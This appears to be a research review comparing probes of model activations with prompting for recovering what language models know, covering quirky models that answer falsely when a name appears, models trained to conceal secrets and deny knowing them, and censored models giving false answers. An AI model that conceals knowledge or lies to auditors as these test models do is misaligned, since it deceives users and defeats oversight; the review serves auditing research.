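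Varied wording was a greater problem for the unsupervised probes. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues wrote each dataset's questions in at least ten styles. CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions, fell from recovering 67% of the gap to none of it, and the PCA probe fell from 59% to 6%. The best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%. When all the varied texts ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52% and the PCA probe 64%. The standard ending also helped when the probes were trained on all the data, with the PCA probe reaching 67%. As in the experiments of Zou and colleagues, naming the property in the text helped the probe find it.

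### What changing the name would have recovered

A questioner who knows that a quirky model's answers depend on the name in the prompt can replace "Bob" with "Alice". This would recover roughly the whole gap, because the ceiling comes from prompts with Alice's name and the model's own answers to those prompts score similarly. The best probe recovered less, 89% of the gap across all questions and 75% on the hard ones.

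A real auditor probably wouldn't know that the name "Bob" makes the model answer falsely. Asking directly for the truth might not help, because the models trained on texts ending in "Is the statement factually correct?" learned to give Bob's answer to that question too. An auditor can use a probe without knowing about the name, which is an advantage over asking a question that leaves "Bob" in the prompt.

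But the probes had similar help, because they were trained only on prompts that the model answered truthfully. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would not have labels identifying those prompts. The auditor would have to train the probe on questions whose answers people can check, and assume that the model answers those correctly. The auditor could also use these questions and answers as few-shot examples before a question whose answer is in doubt. Mallen and colleagues did not compare their probes with this or any other way of questioning the model while Bob's name remained in the prompt.

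The experiment therefore shows that a model's activations can encode the correct answer when its output is false, and that a probe can read this information on questions harder than any it was trained on. It does not establish the recovery claim, because changing one word in the prompt produces the same answers as the probe.

It also doesn't show that the model has a single store of truth that its output distorts. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in his prompts and then tested them on Alice's prompts. These probes didn't follow the model's output either. The activations seem to have carried both people's answers whichever name was in the prompt, and the training labels determined which of the two the probe read. Mallen and colleagues doubt that this would hold for every character a model can imitate, since the activations can hold only so much information.

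They also describe a harder case that they did not test, in which a model always uses a mechanism that doesn't track truth but gives the right answer whenever people can check it. Christiano and colleagues raised this problem with their "human simulator".

### A higher score from a method that is given the answer

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method outperforms CCS on quirky models, TruthfulQA and its own 400 scenarios about deceptive models, with an average accuracy of 84.7% against 78.5%. It also reports that the method finds latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive, which sounds very much like the recovery claim.

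MechELK has three steps:

1. It breaks the activations into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It keeps the features that differ most between the text with the correct answer and the texts with wrong answers.
2. It moves the activations slightly along each of these features and measures how the probability of the correct answer changes. It keeps the features that raise this probability by more than a set threshold.
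3. It adds a weighted sum of those features to the activations and reads off the model's new answer.

The measure used in the second step is

$$\text{CKS}_i = \frac{P(y^* \mid h + \epsilon v_i) - P(y^* \mid h - \epsilon v_i)}{2\epsilon}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\epsilon$ is a small number and $y^*$ is the correct answer.

The problem is that the first two steps use $y^*$ as an input. Suppose a model has no information about which of four answers is right, and the researcher supplies C. The method collects features that make C more likely and adds them to the activations, so the model becomes more likely to answer C. That would count as successful elicitation even though there was no knowledge to elicit. A simple control would be to supply a wrong answer and see whether the method "elicits" that as well. Park and colleagues report no such control.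 As described, their method also can't be used on a question whose answer is unknown.

Park and colleagues compare MechELK with five alternatives that use activations, but not with prompting. The averages they state don't match their main results table, where MechELK averages 83.4% and CCS averages 74.0%. The stated average for CCS, 78.5%, is its score for one model on TruthfulQA, and the 78.3% figure appears in none of their tables. They say MechELK reduces false positives by 34% compared with direct probing, but a fall from 28.4% to 12.7% is a reduction of 55%. They also credit CCS to Mallen and colleagues, who tested the method but did not invent it. The errors don't all favour MechELK, since its lead in the table is larger than the stated one, but they make the numbers hard to rely on. Even correct numbers would not support the recovery claim, because of the use of the correct answer.

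### Recognising a dishonest state

An auditor may want to know whether a model is answering truthfully before trying to find the true answer. The first task can be much easier than the second.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that, after models were fine-tuned on incorrect answers, probes separated the honest condition from the dishonest one on TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 1.000 in four of five models. They did so within the first three layers. A model is unlikely to have worked out the answer to a TruthfulQA question that early, so the probes were probably detecting some general effect of the training. Such a probe could warn an auditor that something is wrong, but it wouldn't show which answer is right.

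Mallen and colleagues also built such a warning system. They trained a probe on every layer, recorded the typical pattern of the probes' scores on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far the scores on each new question departed from that pattern. With the best probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. The two groups of questions contain different names, which could make detection easy. But the warning was less reliable on datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the system was probably responding to more than the name.

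Probes that detect lies in one setting can fail in another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests lie-detection probes on true and false statements that follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." This instruction leads the user to expect a false statement instead of the usual true one. Many of the probes failed to generalise to these statements, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect whether a statement was what the user expected.

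### Models that keep a secret

Quirky models have a switch that their makers know about. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested methods for an auditor who has no such switch. They fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. One gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but won't say what it is. The third gives advice that fits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

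A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. It always saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model. In some trials it also saw the output of a tool that reads the model's activations, and in others it saw text that the model produced under special prompting, for example when the model had to continue a partly written reply or write the user's side of the conversation. The table gives the auditor's success rate (%) when the exchange was a direct attempt to extract the secret.

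| Help given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Best tool that reads activations | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Best prompting method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Prompting did better than reading activations in all three cases, although neither did well on the secret word. (For the encoded instruction, the figure is a similarity score for the best of five guesses.) Cywiński and colleagues think reading activations did worse because a model can refuse a direct request without using its secret. If the model doesn't represent the secret while it refuses, the secret can't be read from its activations.

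Their other test supports this explanation. When the user made an ordinary request, such as asking for a hint, reading the activations raised the auditor's success at identifying the secret word from 42.1% to 85.1%. Activations from the original model, which did not have the secret, gave no such benefit. The model had to use the secret word to give hints, so it had to represent the word. Cywiński and colleagues tested the special prompting only with the direct requests, so this result shows that activations can provide information beyond a single reply, but not whether they provide any beyond good questioning.

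None of the study's tools was a truth probe. One shows which words an intermediate layer is closest to predicting, and another uses sparse autoencoders. A truth probe could only judge statements that someone had already thought to test, such as "The secret word is gold". The study's prompting methods are also stronger than those available to an ordinary user, because they require control over parts of the conversation that a chat service normally fills in itself.

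How a model learns its secret can also distort the comparison. In an earlier version of the study, the training data for two of the models contained little besides the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that reading those activations worked unrealistically well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to avoid this. They also acknowledge that a person might uncover the models' secrets through a longer conversation, which would make it harder to show that special methods are needed.

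### Models trained to censor

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied censored models instead of giving models artificial secrets. Some open-weight models from Chinese developers give false or evasive answers about politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. These models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

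The test used 90 questions on 12 subjects and two censored Qwen3 models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected answers from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check them, which gave more than 1,500 facts. They then tried to detect which of the Qwen3 models' answers were false.

The simplest method was to show the model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. The second was to ask the model directly whether its last reply contained anything inaccurate or biased. The third was a supervised linear probe trained on unrelated statements. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of false answers identified as false and the share of truthful answers identified as truthful, so guessing scores 50%.

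| Method | 32B: false answers caught | 32B: truthful answers flagged | 32B: balanced accuracy | 8B: false answers caught | 8B: truthful answers flagged | 8B: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the answer as another model's | 80.9 | 8.3 | 86.3 | 95.5 | 29.0 | 83.2 |
| Model is asked about its own reply | 77.6 | 27.0 | 75.3 | 20.5 | 51.6 | 34.4 |
| Linear probe | 85.7 | 43.0 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 3.2 | 82.7 |
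| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 89.8 | 6.1 | 91.8 | 99.1 | 6.5 | 96.3 |

Questioning beat the probe by 15 points on the larger model and matched it on the smaller one. A poor question could still do much worse than the probe. When the researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter model about its own reply, it reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Presenting the same text as someone else's work raised balanced accuracy by almost 49 points. The censorship seems to have affected the model's answers about the subject and about itself much more than its judgement of text presented as someone else's.

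On the larger model, the probe caught more false answers than the best question did, so at least 4.8% of the false answers must have been caught by the probe but missed by the question. This isn't evidence that the probe recovered the truth, because it also flagged 43% of the truthful answers. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe raised few false alarms and the question caught more falsehoods, so the two might work well together. But the false-alarm estimates for this model are imprecise, with a standard error of 9 percentage points for the question.

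The probe's training was also unusual. Each of its 306 pairs contained the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate, so the probe never had to distinguish a true statement from a false one. On TruthfulQA its AUROC was only 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller, and on answers to the ten development questions it was about 0.55 for both. These scores are hard to reconcile with the balanced accuracy of 82.7% in the final test. Part of the difference may arise because Casademunt and colleagues left out test answers on which their measures of accuracy conflicted. Until someone repeats the final test's result on other subjects, it is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. The study did not include CCS or any other unsupervised probe.

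Detecting a false answer doesn't supply the true one. To test whether the true answers could be recovered, Casademunt and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as found if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. The table gives the percentage of facts found.

| Method | 32B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 68.8 | 26.5 |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9 | 49.7 |
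| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 85.1 | 60.9 |
| Shifting the activations while the model writes | 84.9 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary questions | 97.8 | 97.8 |

Shifting the activations uses a direction derived from the same data as the probe, so of the methods here it comes closest to reading out what the probe detects. It did almost as well as few-shot prompting on the larger model but worse on the smaller one. Few-shot prompting also worked on much larger models, raising the share of facts found from 26% to 92% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 40% to 67% on Qwen3.5-397B.

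The example answers in the few-shot prompts were to unrelated Questions and came from the censored models themselves, so they can't have supplied the missing facts. Honest examples may not be necessary, since Casademunt and colleagues found that filling the prompt with random conversation also made the answers noticeably more honest, perhaps because the censorship training used short conversations.

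The design makes questioning more likely to succeed, though. The selection favoured questions that drew false answers over those that drew refusals, and the models sometimes answered these questions truthfully without help. The same methods might fail on a model that never answers truthfully without help. No method eliminated the false answers.

### Fine-tuning as a third route

On the smaller Qwen model, fine-tuning worked better than prompting or shifting the activations. It raised the share of facts found from 26.5% to 73.2%, 12 points above the best prompting method. The training examples showed the model admitting to deception in its earlier replies. They had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model.

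Fine-tuning is therefore an alternative to both probing and prompting when an auditor has access to the weights. Wen and colleagues had already shown, with internal coherence maximisation, that a model can improve at a task by training on its own labels. In the censored models, training also brings out knowledge that the developers had taught the model to withhold. If a probe seemed to recover something that questions could not, a fair comparison would also require testing whether some unrelated training would make the model say it.

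Fine-tuning isn't reliable either. On the larger model, it found fewer facts than few-shot prompting. It also lowered that model's balanced accuracy at judging its original answers from 86.3% to 79.8%, although the smaller model's rose slightly.

The effect of the choice of training data is hard to predict. Training on ordinary conversations, which nobody had designed to encourage honesty, also made the answers more truthful. When the researchers kept the same questions but had DeepSeek write the replies, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that the original replies may have changed the models' values as well as making them more honest. If so, an auditor who fine-tunes a model would be questioning a slightly different model from the original.

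## Do ordinary models hold knowledge that questioning does not bring out?

Ordinary models, which nobody has trained to hide or distort their answers, also make mistakes that a probe can correct. The best evidence concerns simple facts, such as who wrote a book. Almost all of it comes from supervised probes, so it is only indirect evidence about CCS and other unsupervised probes.

A probe can also outperform a prompt without revealing hidden knowledge. The probe may have learned the task from its labels, or the prompt may have been poor. The probe may also respond to how hard a question is or how familiar an answer looks, rather than whether the answer is true.

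### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge by how well a score derived from the model ranks candidate answers. For each question $q$, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and count the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

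Here $a$ is a correct answer, $\tilde{a}$ is a wrong one, $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs and $S$ is the scoring method. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The measure is similar to an AUROC for a single question, and a value of 1 counts as full knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations ranks answers significantly better, on average, than every score computed from its output probabilities.

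Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all trained to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. If the samples did not include the reference answer, they added it.

They used three output-based scores. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, the model judges a proposed answer, and the score is the probability that it picks "correct" over "incorrect". They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model could answer nearly all of these questions.

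One test question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores for the six candidates.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Self-judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
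| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, the probe shows full knowledge. But its highest score is 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every candidate, including both correct ones. Ranking answers well therefore doesn't show that the probe can classify a given statement as true or false.

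### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

The probe ranked answers significantly better than the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Self-judgement was the best output-based score in every combination, and it accounts for the small gap on Llama.

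For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the correct answer was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions, even though the model had never produced it in sampling.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of this. Counts in the appendix suggest that questions about spouses had more than 200 distinct candidates on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first. But the question about the bus had only four wrong candidates, so a random ranking would put a given correct answer above all of them one time in five.

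The practical gain was much smaller than the gap in ranking. Taking the model's most likely continuation at each step gave 21.2% accuracy. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability gave 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score gave 23.7%. Always choosing a correct answer when the samples included one would have given 44.3%, so choosing by probe score succeeded on only about half of those questions. Gekhman and colleagues did not include self-judgement, their strongest output-based score, in this comparison. The probe's lead over the best available questioning method could therefore be smaller than 1.4 points.

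### Labels, prompts and familiar names

The labels cannot have supplied the missing facts, because Gekhman and colleagues used separate facts for the training and test questions. Knowing who one person married does not reveal who another person married. The probe could still have learned from the labels which answers look right, for example that a spouse's name usually fits the person's country and century. They limited this effect by choosing facts that are hard to guess, but they report no control that would measure it, such as a classifier trained on the same labels and given only the text of the question and answer.

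The prompt is a more serious weakness. Each question had one wording, and the model saw no worked examples and could not reason before answering. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might do significantly better. Their definition requires the probe to beat every output-based score, but they tested only three, plus some ratings the model gave in words, which performed poorly in early trials. They could also have used the 2,000 labelled questions as examples in the self-judgement prompt, or to train the model to give better verdicts.

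The difficulty of the question cannot explain the result, since it is the same for every candidate being ranked. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe on a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If a probe is trained on whatever answers a model happens to give, the right ones mostly come from questions familiar to the model and the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, so the probe may learn to recognise familiar questions.

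Familiarity is harder to rule out as an explanation. The correct answers in the probe's training data were the model's own first choices, so the probe might have learned to favour likely answers. The answers the model never sampled are evidence against this, because the model gave them very low probabilities. But the researchers added only correct answers from outside the model's samples. If the probe favoured something about how the reference database writes names, it would have appeared to detect correct answers. The researchers could have tested this by also adding a wrong name from the database, such as someone else's spouse.

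The answers come from Wikidata, a public database, so the correct answers are known independently of the model and the probe. The result held on new questions, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test new wordings. The probe also learned the task from labels and had much more help than the questioner. This is good evidence that a model can represent a fact it doesn't produce when asked once in a simple way, but it doesn't establish the recovery claim.

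### Giving the questioner the same labels

An earlier experiment shows how much the extra labels can matter. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared zero-shot prompting with supervised probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Both models are now very old, but few later comparisons gave prompting and probes the same labels. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Questions | GPT2-XL, prompt | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, prompt | GPT-J, probe |
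|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science questions with two options | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| True and false claims | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe beat prompting by the most on the true and false claims, where prompting did little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template for each dataset and think better ones probably exist, especially for these claims.

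They then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers and asked it the questions again. Its answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on the claims. The probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on the general questions. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so it can learn more from the same labels than a linear probe can. Still, the result undermines the idea that the probe's original lead showed that the model had knowledge it could not express in its output.

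Liu and colleagues also examined how the two methods disagreed. Some researchers had compared these disagreements to lying, in which a model "knows" that a statement is false but affirms it. That would require the probe to be confidently right when the answer is confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets and more common on the true and false claims, where the probe also made more confident mistakes.

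In most disagreements, at least one method was uncertain. Often the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe gave a score near 0.5. The probe did better in those cases partly because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, not because it strongly favored the right answer.

On the general questions and the science questions, the prompt was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two:

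$$p_{\text{combined}} = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{prompt}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was chosen using 500 labelled questions. For GPT-J on the science questions, combining the probe and the prompt reached 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the prompt alone. The probe was therefore missing some information that the answers contained. The combination rule was also fixed before testing on new questions, as required, but the result doesn't establish recovery because the method used labels and only one prompt.

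### Reading difficulty instead of truth

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had models write answers freely and used supervised probes to predict whether each answer was right. They found that the probes' accuracy depended heavily on which token they read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most of the useful information is at "Hartford", not at the end of the sentence.

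The table gives AUROCs for the probe at that token, a probe that reads the end of the question before the model has written anything, the best score based on output probabilities, and the better of two versions of self-judgement. WinoBias tests whether a model matches a pronoun to the right person when a gender stereotype may point to the wrong one.

| Model and data | Output probability | Self-judgement | Probe before the answer | Probe at the answer |
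|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

A probe applied to the question alone, before the model answers, can only estimate how likely the model is to get it right, yet it reaches an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.82. On WinoBias, it might do so by detecting which sentences go against a stereotype. AUROC is higher still at the answer token, which suggests that the probe also detects something about the answer, but much of its apparent ability to detect truth could come from detecting how hard the question is.

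One way to separate these is to train a second probe on a different model's activations. If that probe predicts the first model's mistakes equally well, the signal probably concerns the question and not anything that only the first model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) measures the advantage of a model's own activations in this way:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best other}}} \times 100$$

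For example, if the probe on the model's own activations scored 0.85 and the best probe on another model's activations scored 0.80, the advantage would be 25% of the possible improvement. The same work cites a 2025 finding that much of the reported accuracy of such probes comes from superficial patterns in the questions.

Orgad and colleagues ran a different test that also removed the effect of difficulty. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. For Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy on trivia, WinoBias and mathematics. The gains reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or had no clear preference.

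Those large gains should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers used the correct answers to define the groups. In one group, at least half of the samples for each question gave the same wrong answer and at least one was right. Majority voting fails on such questions almost by definition, so any method that sometimes chose another answer would do better. Gains were minimal where the model was mostly right. The overall improvement is still evidence that the probe can tell some right answers from wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues present this use of the probe as a way to diagnose errors rather than fix them.

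When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other nine, most scored above chance but rarely beat the model's output probabilities. The exceptions mostly involved similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness instead of a universal one. Alternatively, the labels may have taught each probe to recognise success on a particular task. In either case, the strong results meet the condition of known answers and hold on new questions from the same dataset, but they depend on labels for the task itself.

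### Does the probe beat the model's own confidence?

Output confidence is a useful baseline because it needs no labels and almost no extra computation. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) compared it with more than 2,000 probes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They rejected a model's least certain answers first and measured how quickly the quality of the remaining answers improved. Their score is 1 for a perfect order of rejection, 0 for a random order and negative for one worse than random.

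The table shows the results on short answers for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The probe reads activations from a middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. Output confidence is the probability of the whole answer.

| What the probe learned from | Llama, probe | Llama, output | Gemma, probe | Gemma, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
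| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

When trained with labels from the test dataset, the probe did better than output confidence on Llama and worse on Gemma. The best of the other probes beat output confidence on Gemma by only 0.02. When the training data came from other datasets, only one method beat output confidence on short answers. It did so in one setting, by 0.02, and it uses the output probability.

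The comparison favours probes more when answers are long. Output confidence was no better than a random order on either model, while a probe trained on the same dataset scored 0.32 on both. Most of that lead disappeared when the probe was trained on other datasets, though the loss was smaller when the researchers marked answers with a language model instead of an automatic consistency score. The lead is also only over a single probability, and Stacey and colleagues did not test a prompt that asks the model to check its answer.

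Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough to train a probe to useful accuracy, and that more brought modest gains. A probe is unlikely to learn many new facts from so few labels. But Shrivastava and colleagues have put 128 examples in a single prompt, so someone prompting the model could often use the same labels. Srey and colleagues also found that probes were clearly less accurate when moved to new datasets, especially across different kinds of task.

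### Analogies, tools, games and grammar

Researchers have made similar comparisons for properties other than truth. McGovern, Craig and colleagues tested whether models recognise two kinds of analogy, and reported one of the largest gaps between probing and prompting (*When Models Know More Than They Say*, April 2026).

The rhetorical task used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert had marked phrases with a parallel structure. Given one phrase, a method had to rank other phrases from the same sermon by how parallel they were. The narrative task used short stories written to illustrate proverbs, and a method had to find stories with the same proverb. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if all the right candidates come first. If there is only one right candidate, the score is 1 divided by its rank.

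| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Llama 1B | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompting, Llama 8B | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Best supervised probe, Llama | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of activations, no labels, Llama | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Distance between phrases in the text | 0.98 | – |
| Prompting, GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The rhetorical result depends little on labels. Measuring the similarity between two phrases' activations, without any training, gave 0.89. This is one of the few label-free results in this area, though it did not use a truth probe.

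The distance between the phrases is a much bigger problem. Parallel phrases are usually close together, and a method that used only the distance between them scored 0.98, higher than any probe on the activations alone. McGovern and colleagues took the activations from a pass over the whole sermon, so the activations could reflect each phrase's position. They shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove that clue. The probe may therefore have used information about position that was missing from the prompts.

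The prompt was also very weak for the Llama models. Each prompt contained 20 candidates. If one is right and the order is random, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{20}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{20}\right) \approx 0.18$$

which is almost exactly what both models scored. The prompts required a numerical score for every candidate and written reasons for the top three, in a fixed format. That is a lot to ask of a model with one billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter model did no better. The failure may therefore lie in carrying out the instructions, not in expressing a particular piece of knowledge.

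On the narrative task, the prompted Llama models scored the right candidate higher than a wrong one less than half the time, so their answers were again no better than guesses. The tie at 0.35 therefore may not mean that both methods found the same limited knowledge.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.90 and 0.91 on the rhetorical task when simply asked, so the task can be done from the text without the clue about distance. Because McGovern and colleagues did not probe these models, the result doesn't show that prompting recovers everything they represent. The experiment has independent labels and tests on held-out examples, but it doesn't count as a case of recovery because the inputs were unequal and the prompts were weak.

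The imbalance in effort between probing and prompting is especially clear in a study of tool use. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to sort requests into eight classes, according to whether they need outside information, further processing or a change to some external system. The probes were 92.5% to 94.8% accurate, and the same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while each prompt contained four examples, too few to cover all eight classes. The classes also follow rules that the researchers devised, such as classifying a request by its literal verb.

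The probes must have used more than individual words. On requests with misleading wording, they beat classifiers based on the text or on another model's sentence representations by about 20 to 24 points. The models therefore represent something useful about what a request needs, but the study doesn't show that they already hold knowledge of the researchers' classification and fail to report it.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares probes with what models state about hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's strategy. Probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five cases. For two features that are nonlinear functions of the observations, a simpler baseline stayed near chance, which suggests that the models had computed something that labels alone would not supply. The exception was the secret word in the game Chameleon, where asking the model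 worked better than comparing its activations with its own representations of the candidate words, without training on labels. This fits the suspicion that training on labels gives probes much of their advantage, although the type of question also differed.

Grammar offers a stronger test of what labels contribute. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell ordinary English sentences from copies with words randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled, so no person had to judge any sentence. On most tests of real grammatical errors, the probe beat the probability the model assigned to the sentence. The English probe also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC on Swedish was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for probability.

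The English labels can hardly have taught the probe Swedish grammar, so the model must have supplied most of that information. Difficulty does not convincingly explain the result either, and the probe did worse than probability at judging whether grammatical sentences were plausible, so it was not just tracking likelihood. But measuring probability is different from asking the model a question, and Wang and colleagues did not use direct questions as a main baseline because some of their models had not been trained to answer them. The result meets the conditions of known answers, no labels for the test task and new data, but not the condition of comparable questioning.

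### Does reasoning close the gap?

Most of these comparisons required an immediate answer. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), a supervised probe raised accuracy on a set of algorithmic problems from 51.0% to 55.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 45.1% to 50.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model could write out the steps to problems like these, so the probe's lead over direct answers is weak evidence that it would also beat fuller questioning.

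Reasoning can also help models recall plain facts, as Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2026. Reasoning's lead over direct answers persisted, and often grew, as they drew more samples. Less capable models gained more, and the researchers take this as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge and that reasoning helps to express it. The finding is directly relevant to the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out*, because those samples came from fairly small models told to reply with only a name.

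*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) concludes that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. For example, a model might name the same wrong venue all eight times it is asked where the band Oasis played its first show. Writing out its reasoning might help it recall the right venue when the question alone did not. The paper also considers two other explanations. The model might infer the venue from other facts, such as the band's home city and the clubs there, or reasoning might simply make its answers more varied. More variety could produce one right answer among many, but it could not make the model consistently right.

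*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that training this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning, using a reward for correct answers, improved recall further and worked better than fine-tuning on correct reasoning that the original model had written. This training uses labels, as a supervised probe does, and here too the model could state some of the knowledge that had seemed missing.

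Reasoning also changes the activations that a probe reads. Srey and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation generally made their probes worse at predicting mistakes, although the models' answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning restored part of the loss and occasionally gave better results than direct answering. So an auditor can't assume that a probe trained on immediate answers will work as well after a model has reasoned.

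The gains from probing in *Inside-Out* and from reasoning in the later work come from different models and questions, so they don't show whether reasoning would close the gap. A direct test would use the questions for which the probe's top-ranked answer was one the model had never produced when sampled. The same model would reason about each question and give one final answer, without seeing the correct answer among the candidates. For a fair comparison, the probe would have to choose from candidates assembled without knowledge of the correct answer.
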